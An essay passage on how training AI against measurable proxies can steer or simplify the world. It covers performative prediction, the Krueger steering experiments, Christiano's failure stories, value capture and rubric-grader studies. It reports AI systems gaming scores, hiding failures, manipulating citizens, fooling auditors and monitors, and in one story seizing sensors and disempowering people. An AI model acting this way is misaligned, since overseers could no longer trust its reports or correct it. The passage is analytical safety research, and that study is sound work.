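The other four axioms are harder to deny. The argument depends most on the axiom of incomplete evaluation, which can be false for narrow tasks such as formal verification, where a computer checks that a program or proof meets an exact specification. The model also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort aimed at it. Wang and Huang accept that the effect is weaker when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. They propose a direct test of giving one AI model larger and larger sets of tools and checking whether its unmeasured work gets worse, but they leave it for future research. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that a capable enough agent would start putting some effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

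### Learning and steering

These models describe how an agent divides its resources among features, but they don't cover an agent that changes who turns up to be scored. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner study that possibility as part of performative prediction, where a prediction influences what it predicts. For example, a traffic app that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it.

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model by its risk, which is its average error on a fixed set of cases. Performative risk is the model's average error on the cases that appear once people are using it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split it like this:

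performative risk = error on the old cases + (error on the new cases − error on the old cases)

All these errors are the new model's. Learning lowers the new model's error on the old cases. The difference in brackets is the effect of steering, and it is negative when the new model brings in easier cases. The table applies this split to the invented help desk.

| | Error on the old queries | Effect of steering | Final error |
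|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 16% | none | 16% |
| Option A: better answers | 14% | none | 14% |
| Option B: a long form | 16% | −4.9 points | 11.1% |
| Both changes together | 14% | −4 points | 10% |

With both changes, the final error falls by six points and the desk helps 810 people, 30 fewer than now. Four of the six points come from the form, though an overseer might credit the AI with all of them. The overseer could separate the two effects by running the new system on a saved set of old queries. That would show where the gain came from but not whether it was good, since the help page would have the same steering effect as the form.

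Whether training favours steering depends on the method. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first one produces. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once the world had responded to that other model instead. Developers often retrain a model on the latest data, which tends to settle on a stable model if people's behaviour doesn't respond too strongly to the model. Each round of retraining takes the latest data as given, so it doesn't favour a model for the changes it will cause.

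The population can still drift, and a stable model can still be bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict the models. If the help desk retrained its AI only on queries that got past the form, those queries would contain no evidence that the form should be removed.

### The first demonstration

In the first experiments on this problem, Krueger and colleagues showed that changing the training method can make a system start steering even if its score stays the same. In their simplest test, a program predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero. The best guess for both is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The program can therefore reduce its later error by making a larger one now.

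Programs with ordinary training almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now made the high guess, even though the measure of error was the same, especially when the population was large and replacement was frequent. Ordinary training corrects a program only for its error in the current round, whereas the replacement step can favour copies whose earlier guesses have made their surroundings easier.

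A second test, in which each move in a game affects the next round's reward, gave similar results. A standard learning method without a population or replacement also failed that test in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting point. Steering can therefore occur without population-based training.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them, and their interest in a topic grew each time they saw it. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The researchers had built both effects into the simulation, so this result proves little by itself. The comparison between training methods matters more. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of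 users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further.

The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly accurate recommenders can detect the opportunity. If so, finding no steering in a weak system is poor evidence about a stronger one. But the threshold comes from one small simulation, whose results also depended on the mix of users changing faster than the users' interests did.

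The researchers tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each program to a different copy of its environment. A program that has made its surroundings easier then leaves the benefit to another. In the simple tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although steering still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten programs and replacement at every step. In the news recommender, swapping made no significant difference to how far or how fast the users changed. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit that setting because the audiences in the different copies become less alike, and the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. Real towns and hospitals also differ, so the same problem could arise there.

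### Accurate predictions that explain nothing

An overseer might try to catch steering by comparing a system's predictions with what happens. One common check is calibration, which requires, for example, that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance actually happen. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a program can always learn calibrated predictions efficiently, however its predictions affect events, but also shows that such predictions can be useless.

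In the example, the prediction changes an event's true chance of happening, which is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below if it is higher. A program that switches at random between 50% and very slightly more is right on average, because its two small errors cancel out. If the two predictions are close enough together, the program passes any calibration test that treats nearly equal predictions nearly alike. But its predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes, because they are almost the same every time and about half the events happen. Its average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this example.

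Suppose that the event is finishing school. A program that always predicted 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because students would follow the prediction and only 1% would finish. A program that always predicted 100% would have the same error, because 99% would finish. Both programs get the best possible score, so the score rewards making students alike, whether nearly all of them finish or almost none do. Real students are much less suggestible than this, so the example shows only that the problem is possible.

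A trial on a small group may not reveal the problem either. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the worst case, the people in the trial respond in ways that confirm the predictions, while the wider population responds in ways that refute them. The more a system changes people, the weaker the guarantee a trial can provide about its accuracy elsewhere. In the paper's example, which uses German employment records, a job centre gives training places to the people a model rates as most at risk of long-term unemployment. As the centre assigns more people to training, the guarantee of the model's accuracy for the whole country weakens. The guarantee is an upper limit on the error, so the actual error could be much smaller.

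### Four conditions for harmful simplification

These models and experiments suggest that training will push an AI agent towards harmful simplification when four conditions hold together: the agent can change what the score measures, its training gives it credit for doing so, simplifying takes less effort than improving, and the overseer doesn't see the loss. Simplification can also happen by accident, or because the overseer wants it, as with the German foresters.

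Some systems can't change what the score measures. A program that labels stored X-rays doesn't change the X-rays, but one that decides which patients get appointments also decides who appears in the clinic's figures. An agent with more tools will usually have more ways to affect the people and cases behind its score.

It can be hard to tell whether training rewards a system for simplifying the world. A score that developers calculate on a fixed set of old cases does not. But a company might train several versions of a system on old cases, release them all, and keep the version that performs best after release. That choice works like the replacement step in population-based training, and someone who inspected only the training program would miss it.

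An agent that can easily improve its work has less to gain from simplifying the world. At the invented help desk, adding a form would be much easier than improving the answers enough to get the same score. More capable AI could shift this balance in either direction, because it would find real improvements easier but might also be better at finding ways to change people and cases.

An overseer who sees the loss can change the score or stop the agent, but may do neither. Nyerere saw some of the damage in Tanzania and carried on. The loss is often hard to see because it comes late, as it did in the spruce forests, or because it falls on people missing from the records, whom the overseer would have to find.

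## How simplification could become a catastrophe

Most harmful simplification would only be wasteful. The help desk with the long form lets down a hundred people a week, but a new manager could scrap the form. AI safety researchers usually reserve the word "catastrophe" for harm that nobody can undo, such as enormous numbers of deaths or people permanently losing the power to decide what happens next. Some think a great many small simplifications could together cause such harm.

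### "What failure looks like"

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he doubts the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers. The first part of his alternative is a slow decline that starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others.

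Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages on him and repeat whatever works. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error won't work, because no quick result shows which advice was good, so somebody has to understand the question. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live well.

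Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through far more strategies than a person can and keep the ones that score well. Today, people can steer society to some extent by thinking and talking about the future they want. He expects their reasoning to have less and less influence compared with systems refined by trial and error.

Suppose a police force relies on AI systems scored on the number of complaints and on how safe people say they feel. At first the scores might improve because policing improves. Eventually, in Christiano's account, the gains come from hiding the force's failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Hiding failures is false reporting, suppressing complaints is tampering, and turning citizens into people who feel safe whatever happens is simplification. His argument holds for any mixture of these, so evidence that AI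 systems cheat would support it without showing that they simplify the world.

People respond by improving the measures and banning the worst tricks, and for a while this works. But as the systems grow more complicated, they become too hard to repair with human reasoning alone, so AI takes over the repairs too, again using trial and error to optimize for something easy to measure. In the end, millions of systems with simple goals work against any large reform. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength.

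Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and well-informed people could disagree in good faith about whether the AI systems had worse goals than shareholders or corrupt officials.

### How each repair adds another measure

The proxy theorems model one agent with one fixed score, whereas the people in Christiano's scenario keep correcting the score. His later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes those corrections in detail. AI systems start to run factories, warehouses and investment funds. Soon nobody can judge a factory's design by studying it, so people judge by results, such as whether the products sell and whether cities stay safe in war games. Some early results turn out to be false, and people fix the problem each time.

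| What goes wrong | The repair |
|---|---|
| An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme | A large penalty if a gain later turns out to be fraudulent |
| A factory and its auditors produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it | Scores use the corrected figures, with a penalty, and further audits check the auditors |
| In a war game, drones let a city fall but corrupt its communications so that all looks well | Satellites and other sensors also watch the city |

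The repairs work, and AI systems learn to avoid anything that might look suspicious a year later. If someone threatens an auditor, a camera in the office records it, and if someone corrupts the link to a camera, a hundred other cameras can record it.

Meanwhile, the world becomes harder to understand. The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Drones can steal and kidnap without anyone knowing who sent them, so governments add more cameras and elaborate bookkeeping to trace attacks. People can tell that the new rules work because they stay safe, but they can't explain how the rules work. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives some reasons to expect this. AI systems may have seen far more data about their own field than any person has, they think quickly, and there may be very many of them. People now have to understand a field quite well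 before they can put AI to work in it, but AI may take over that task as well.

People in the story also train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, and at first the warnings lead to real improvements. But a system trained to find frightening stories can always find one, so people eventually can't tell true warnings from false ones and stop listening. When they investigate, ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while sceptical ones always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way a person would understand.

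At the end of the story, machines seize or destroy the sensors, fill the records with perfect news, and kill or disempower anyone who tries to intervene. This is tampering. The long period before it is closer to simplification, though an odd kind, because the world gets simpler only in the records, where nothing ever goes wrong. The reports stay broadly accurate for most of that time, but AI can improve the sensors only by measures people already have. To add a new kind of measure, a person has to think of a new kind of danger, and people in the story do this far too slowly.

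In Christiano's story, AI is somewhat harder to align than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He places the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and doesn't offer it as a forecast. The story goes from a world that seems "kind of weird" to runaway technological change in about three years. He would find a much slower version significantly less frightening, since people would have time to solve the problems.

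### Scale, reserves and variety

In arguments like these, four changes turn local harm into catastrophe: simplification spreads almost everywhere, it uses up the unmeasured things a society would need in order to recover, people lose the skill to notice what they have lost, and they stop wanting it.

Scale matters because it removes people's alternatives. A customer can leave one bad help desk, and some Tanzanian farmers ran away from the planned villages. If every bank, clinic and benefits office used AI systems trained on similar scores, people would have nowhere else to go and no unaffected service to compare with their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence through many small shifts, without any single breakthrough in AI. Institutions currently need human workers, which gives those workers some power over them. A clerk can bend a rule for a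 hard case or refuse an order. An office with no clerks could gradually stop doing what people want without anyone deciding that it should.

Reserves help people recover when something goes wrong. German foresters could bring spiders back to the spruce plantations because the spiders had survived elsewhere. If every forest in Europe had been spruce of the same age, there might have been none left to bring back.

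Variety is also a kind of reserve, and rankings can destroy it. In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, some concentrated on academic research, some on corporate law and others on serving poor local communities. The ranking depends mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates find jobs. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the ranking and then lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools have since given up their original missions.

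When all the schools are alike, nobody can see what a different kind would have achieved. But people who remember the old missions could revive one if they had enough money. Recovering lost variety is slow and expensive, but it is usually possible unless the thing lost is something like a species.

### Losing the skill to notice

An overseer who knows the work can often see problems that the score misses. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that AI erodes this skill, because people maintain it by doing the work themselves and the AI now does that work. A lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts without writing any may get worse at noticing when a clause is missing. On this view, better AI can weaken oversight, because the overseer does less of the work first-hand and the AI's remaining errors are harder to spot.

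The article's firmest evidence comes from flight simulators. Professional pilots sometimes failed to act on problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its mistaken prompts without checking. They made these errors about 55% of the time in situations where they could have checked the information they needed. This is strong evidence that people rely too heavily on a system that is usually right, but weaker evidence of lost skill, because the pilots may have known how to check and not done it.

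Regular practice without automation is a known remedy. Pilots have to fly without the autopilot regularly, and the article recommends similar practice for other professions. But this practice takes time and doesn't raise most scores, so a firm that manages by scores will be tempted to cut it.

### When people come to want the score

People could also stop wanting to correct course. In what Nguyen calls "value capture", people with rich or still-forming values encounter a simplified version of them, typically a number, and let it take over their decisions without adapting it.

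A relative of Nguyen's went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met the day's target. He doubts they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than anything they had to weigh against it.

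People captured by a metric may not notice. An academic can keep saying that she cares about truth while she judges each of her articles by its citations and writes more of whatever did well. Capture can also happen without a reward. The committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, stated clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments still became intensely concerned with their positions, even though nothing concrete depended on them.

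Nguyen thinks the harm comes mostly from values that fit a person poorly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and he came home happy. People adjust their values like this by living with them. But they can't adjust a ranking or a step count, because institutions need these measures to mean the same thing everywhere.

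He accepts that a fixed, shared target is sometimes justified despite this drawback, for instance in cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population. He also doesn't object to someone who counts steps for a few months and then asks whether they feel any healthier, because that person still has a fuller idea of health and can stop counting if it doesn't help.

Value capture matters to the argument about catastrophe because it leaves nobody to object. When a proxy fails in the ordinary way, somebody still wants what it was meant to measure and eventually complains. Once everybody, including the overseer, wants the proxy itself, nobody is disappointed when it fails.

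Nguyen's cases involve wristbands and rankings, but an AI model can also influence people's values one conversation at a time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of this in real use, including replies that give a confident moral verdict or tell users what they should value when the AI could have helped them work out their own view.

Value capture clearly happens, but it doesn't have to last. Nguyen gave up on the climbing scale, and his relative, who had no Fitbit targets to meet, could see what her friends were missing. Value capture would be much more dangerous if it spread so far that nobody was left who could see what was missing.

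### Would people stop it in time?

AI may not favour measurable goals so strongly. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way to find the best solution within a set of limits, and he later used it to plan his own meals. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, but the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually settled for a common-sense diet. People often discover quickly where a new method stops being useful, and after decades of computing they still care about things that computers can't calculate.

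But Dantzig could read the menu before anyone followed it, whereas an AI system that acts on its own may change its surroundings before anyone has looked at its plan.

Tobias Baumann, commenting on Christiano's post, objects that human organisations also pursue goals that are easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agrees that AI needn't be better at pursuing easily measured goals, but his claim is about current machine learning, which largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works.

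AI progress since 2019 doesn't settle whether Christiano is right. According to the World Economic Forum article, the best AI system in 2023 could fix under 5% of a set of real software problems, while leading systems now fix well over 90% of a version that people have checked. Christiano would expect this, since a test can show whether a repair works. But benchmarks can measure progress only on things that someone has found a way to score, so the lack of similar figures for wise advice tells us little about how good the advice is.

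Markets and voters might also notice bad outcomes. Donald Hobson, another commenter on the post, imagines an AI system that is meant to reduce crime but instead makes the crime report form longer. Reported crime falls, but people soon realise why and patch the system. Hobson thinks the system would need many such patches before it found a method that nobody noticed, and that after several scandals people would be slow to trust such systems with anything important.

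Christiano's account already includes the patches. Each one closes a route that people can see, so the remaining routes are increasingly ones they can't. He also fears that a society that is good at fixing small failures may never have a medium-sized one to serve as a warning. The voters in his account sense that something is wrong and push for reform, but they don't know what to aim at. Hobson's example is also an easy one, because a person struggling with a long form still knows about the burglary. Someone whose AI adviser has gradually changed what they hope for isn't aware of any harm to report.

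The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different objection under the same post, arguing that a long period of slow decay is unlikely. If AI systems are fairly well aligned, meaning they mostly try to do what people want, people will immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and to reverse damage such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If people have already lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly all control.

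The commenter SoerenMind replied that fairly aligned systems may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. People could still use the solutions they could check, but if they can check them, supervising AI was relatively easy all along. Christiano told Shulman that the slow stage could be brief, and called it the last period when people could have done something. He also said that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, by November 2026 he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope was that AI systems would find the answer themselves, which is close to what Shulman had predicted.

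### What would make the harm permanent?

Clarke, in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, points out that AI doesn't directly kill everyone in the slow part of Christiano's account. That scenario is therefore an existential catastrophe only if people get stuck in the bad state, and the original post doesn't make clear why they would. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A country could pause when its measures stopped making sense, although in Christiano's stories fear of its rivals gives it a strong reason not to.

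Christiano later wrote that the problem becomes permanent mainly through AI systems that seek power. The second part of *What failure looks like* describes how training may favour systems that seek influence, because scoring well is a good way to get it. Simplification would then make people less able to respond, and the power-seeking systems would do the lasting damage. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", but that warning concerns AI systems gaming their training scores more broadly and is not a forecast about simplification.

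The loss of the skill to notice is the weakest of the four steps from local harm to catastrophe. The other three have some support, since AI is already spreading quickly, and the law schools lost variety while many of their applicants adopted the ranking as their own goal. But the harm would become permanent in this way only if people lost the ability to notice it in almost every field and AI failed to make up for that loss. Rohin Shah, another of Christiano's commenters, thinks it plausible that more capable AI will improve human reasoning instead. In the failure story, though, people won't know which watchdogs to believe. They could test the watchdogs by planting faults in a few factories and keeping the ones that caught them without raising false alarms elsewhere, but this would work only for the kinds of fault that somebody had already imagined.

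## Why a legible world may be worth having, and whether AI can read a complicated one

The arguments so far are mainly about the dangers of a simpler, more readable world. Some people worry more about a world that nobody can read. Others think governments and companies simplified things only because they couldn't read them as they were, and that AI models can now read them without simplification.

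### What a readable state can deliver

A government that can't tell who its citizens are has trouble helping them. Nurses can't call in a child for vaccination if the child isn't on a register, and a tax office with records only of wages will leave other income untaxed. India's rural employment scheme had a similar problem. It pays poor households for manual work, but much of the money disappeared between the treasury and the workers.

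In *Building State Capacity* (2016), the economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar tested a remedy in the state of Andhra Pradesh. Workers and pensioners received cards that checked their fingerprints when they collected their money. The government introduced the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people, so the economists could compare similar places with and without the cards.

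In the areas that got the cards first, workers spent about a fifth less time collecting each payment, and households received about a quarter more from the scheme. The government wasn't spending more, so the extra money must previously have been lost before it reached them. Losses fell by more than a third, although only about half of the payments had moved to the new system after two years. The time workers saved was worth as much as the system cost.

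The same economists later studied a stricter system in Jharkhand, where people had to prove their identity with a fingerprint to collect subsidised food. On its own, this requirement didn't reduce losses, and people who hadn't registered an ID beforehand received 10% less. Andhra Pradesh had let people without cards collect their money the old way. The two programmes differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that an ID system does the most good when people it can't identify can still collect their benefits.

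Standard rules and records also protect people from the whims of whoever is in charge. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, mostly criticises large systems built on abstraction, but it still calls the move to them "largely an improvement", because laws are better than rulers and science better than superstition.

### Could successful alignment make society unreadable?

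Christiano's stories of an unreadable world start with AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) argues that much the same could happen even if every system does what its user wants.

Once a company can build such systems, it will face strong pressure to sell them rather than hoard them. Critch therefore expects them to spread widely and calls the result the "alignment revolution". With so many people able to do so much more, society will become far more complicated. Unless people work very hard to keep its overall structure simple and legible, they will lose track of important developments and find it harder to hold the world economy accountable for keeping them alive and happy. Events will also move too fast for people to monitor, so they will need algorithms to keep other algorithms in check.

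Suppose a million firms each use a loyal AI system to negotiate their supply contracts. Each contract might suit both parties better than any standard form would. But a regulator who wanted to know which firms would fail if one chip factory closed would have to understand a million unusual contracts, even though no firm had done anything wrong and every AI system had obeyed its owner.

Critch thinks it would be a terrible idea to ask AI systems to work out how to govern such a society, because people who hadn't studied the problem themselves would be less able to check whether the answers made sense. He also doubts that giving everyone a more loyal assistant would make society as a whole healthier. If outsiders can't see what an AI system is doing for its owner, they may fight over whether it is fair, even when it is.

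The weakest step in this forecast is the claim that widespread help from AI will make society harder to follow. The same AI systems could just as easily write contracts in a standard form if a regulator required one. Whether they do will depend on who gains from the standard and who can enforce it.

When Critch calls for a simpler, more legible society, he mostly wants companies and their algorithms to be readable to everyone else. This may also sound like what Scott warned against, but Scott's officials wanted villagers to be readable to the state. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* compares AI developers with drug companies, which generally need certification before they make synthetic viruses and have to follow standard safety protocols and admit outside auditors. In 2020, a technology company could build dangerous AI in private with almost no such rules.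 Opening a laboratory to auditors might distort its research a little, but it wouldn't make ordinary people rearrange their lives.

### Surroundings that AI agents build for one another

Teams of AI agents may make their own workplaces hard to read long before society becomes so. A language model can hold a great deal in working memory but loses all of it when that memory resets. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) proposes a solution based on insects. Ants and termites remember very little, yet they build large structures by responding to changes that other insects have made to their surroundings, which biologists call stigmergy. The paper suggests redesigning code repositories, where programmers store their work, on the same principle. A repository would become an environment that guides agents towards some actions and away from others, rather than mainly an archive for human readers.

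Under this idea, agents could still leave marks that people can read. But if only agents use the marks, nobody will notice a problem when the marks become cryptic, at least until a person has to find out what went wrong.

AI models can develop their own shorthand. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compares partners who repeatedly describe things to each other. Pairs of people settled on shared expressions and became very accurate. Pairs of AI models started with low accuracy but also developed conventions and became accurate. Mixed pairs of a person and a model did much worse. People wrote longer messages to an AI partner than to another person, and the models mostly described things by their geometry, while people drew analogies. When the researchers prompted the models to behave more like people in a second experiment, message lengths in the mixed pairs followed the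 human pattern, but the partners still shared fewer words and made more mistakes than pairs of people.

This experiment shows that conventions that work well between AI models don't automatically work for people, and that telling a model to be more humanlike isn't enough to fix this. But the people in it were taking part in the conversation, so it doesn't show that an outsider would struggle to follow a conversation between two models.

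*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* examines failures such as agents' communication drifting until humans can't understand it. It also explains why such failures get harder to correct as agents spread. A company that runs all the agents in a system can change any of them, for instance by making them write in plain language. Companies that share a platform would have to agree on such a rule, and on the open internet no central authority could impose one.

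### Why overseers want AI reasoning to stay readable

Nobody could tell a useful help page from an off-putting form using the invented help desk's log, but a readable account of the AI's reasons might show the difference. Such an account might also reveal a bad plan before the AI carries it out, or help investigators after an accident.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, distinguishes legibility from auditability. An agent is auditable if someone can reconstruct what it did, and legible if people can understand its decisions, including how it planned and why it chose particular tools. Engineers, users and outsiders affected by a decision should all be able to understand the explanation for it. The Consensus therefore advises developers to build proper explanations rather than just produce long logs. It also advises organisations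 that run agents to choose which important decisions agents should flag as they happen.

Readable reasoning is less useful if it is inaccurate, and the Consensus notes research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. People also get tired of reading. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have warned of "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests for confirmation start approving them without looking.

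Requiring readable reasoning could itself cause some simplification. If an agent has to justify every step to an ordinary reader, it may avoid good plans that are hard to explain, much as a doctor might order a needless test because relying on a hunch would look bad in the notes. The requirement is probably still worthwhile for irreversible decisions, but less clearly so for small ones.

### Was simplification the price of poor reading?

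A nineteenth-century ministry couldn't read a million life stories, so it counted households. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* argues that large institutions no longer have to work this way. Its central distinction, from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, is between thin description, which records facts or behaviour without context, and thick description, which also explains what they mean to the people involved.

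People in the Trobriand Islands used to cross dangerous seas in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A table of these trades would make them look pointless. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski lived among the islanders and found that the objects marked achievement and social standing.

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* argues that better metrics won't solve the problem, because any standard measure removes context. A hospital can count how long patients stay and how many return, but it learns little from those figures about whether patients can get back to the lives they want. Institutions have relied on descriptions with little context because only trained people could write or interpret richer ones, and there were never enough such people. Language models could now do part of that writing and interpreting.

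The paper's most practical suggestion builds on qualitative coding, a method from social science. A researcher who studies distress on social media might write a careful definition of one sign of distress, with a scale from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). Assistants then apply it to each post. Writing the definitions is the slow part, because every new subject needs its own. An AI model could both write the definitions for each situation and apply them, and professional coders could check its work by coding some of the same material.

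Suppose a housing office gives tenants a form with four boxes: repairs, rent, neighbours and other. A tenant writes three pages about damp that makes her child's asthma worse and a landlord who threatens to evict her whenever she complains. A clerk ticks "repairs". An AI reader could also note the asthma and the threats, then search every other letter for similar threats, even though the form has no box for them.

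This would partly answer Christiano's worry that people have to imagine each new kind of danger before they can measure it. A model that reads letters could detect a danger that tenants had described but officials hadn't imagined.

The paper is a proposal, so it offers little evidence that AI models can do all this well. It does cite research in which models could tell whether a phrase carried a coded political message or was harmless. AI developers have much more evidence about AI readers, because they use such models to grade other AI systems.

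### How well do AI graders read?

Tests can check a calculation, but not whether medical advice is clear and sensible. Developers often grade such work with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. An AI grader reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared three leading AI models with human experts who had applied rubrics to medical and science answers. The models scored between 79 and 81 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, about as well as experts agree with one another. This strongly supports the idea that AI can apply written criteria at scale. Cheaper graders were less reliable. GPT-4o-mini, for example, agreed with the three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria.

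Graders can also be much better at judging averages than single cases. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used AI graders to score eight AI models on 671 web-design tasks, with about 26 criteria per task. The graders ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but agreed with people in only 34 to 41% of head-to-head comparisons. This may be good enough for a company that wants to know which model is best, but it would be much less reassuring to the tenant whose letter the grader misread.

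### Learning to please the reader

These figures describe graders when no AI system is being trained to earn their approval. Once a developer trains a system to earn a grader's approval, the grader's mistakes also shape what the system learns.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader in some runs and a stronger grader in others. During training, they checked each criterion the grader had newly accepted and counted the credit as undeserved if three leading models all rejected it.

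| Grader used in training | Undeserved new credits, medicine | Undeserved new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic. On a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement before training ended, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

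A better grader therefore helped a lot, but the rubric was also a problem. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of questions, but when they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far more long-winded.

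About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on avoiding something or on getting a claim right. Listing every way an answer could mislead is harder than listing what a good one should contain. The model could therefore score higher by adding material, and as its answers got longer, they contained more false claims. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the rubrics' balance caused the decline. The judges that worked without a rubric were also AI models and might have their own biases.

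Even a score built from a page of written criteria left something out, and quality fell there, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts.

*The Verification Horizon* describes the difficulty as a choice among imperfect methods, since no known method is cheap, broad in what it covers, and hard to fool. Automatic tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what people want. AI judges are cheap and cover much more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts cover a lot and are hard to fool, but developers can't afford enough of them.

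Some changes make an AI grader harder to fool. When graders inspected a web page's code and screenshots, the models they were training wrote longer and longer code to get higher scores. The Qwen team then built a grader that operates the page in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Models trained with it scored higher on new tasks, and their code stayed about the same length. Similarly, an inspector can learn more by visiting a village than by reading its file, as long as the villagers behave normally during the visit.

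The team also used an AI monitor to read the full record of how models solved programming problems. Without the monitor, models passed the tests in a suspicious way, such as by looking up the published solution, in 28.57% of attempts on average. Training with the monitor cut this to 0.56% and raised the share of apparently honest solutions from 40.22% to 60.53%. Automatic tests would have accepted both kinds of solution, so this illustrates what reading the context can add.

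The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The researchers counted a solution as honest if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor, so a trick the monitor missed would also have counted. They looked for new tricks after each stage of training and added them to the monitor's list. They conclude that no fixed reward keeps working as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

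### What people never write down

An AI can read only what somebody recorded. A harbour pilot's feel for the currents, for example, isn't in any file. The same problem occurs in programming, where the Qwen team found tasks whose instructions pointed to private chat messages or depended on what the project's maintainers expected. They used an AI judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match, and training on the rest produced better results.

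Removing those tasks was sensible, since a model can't learn much from an impossible question. But developers also remove or change tasks for convenience. According to *The Verification Horizon*, researchers who want automatic scoring rewrite tasks to suit the checker, drop the ones it can't handle, or score only some aspects of the work. Here the overseers themselves are simplifying the world in which AI systems learn. A system might then do well on tidy tasks but badly on the untidy ones people bring to it.

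One way to reach those untidy tasks is to learn from ordinary users. The Qwen team had a model read more than half a million exchanges between programmers and a coding assistant and label each of the programmers' replies. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20% were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied users usually moved on to their next request. Training on these labels improved the assistant, including by 13.3 percentage points on one internal test. The model had extracted useful feedback from ordinary conversations without a survey.

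But these users were senior engineers at the company, who complained clearly when something went wrong. Many members of the public would stop replying. The hundred people who gave up at the help desk's form wrote nothing, so even a perfect reader of the desk's records would miss them.

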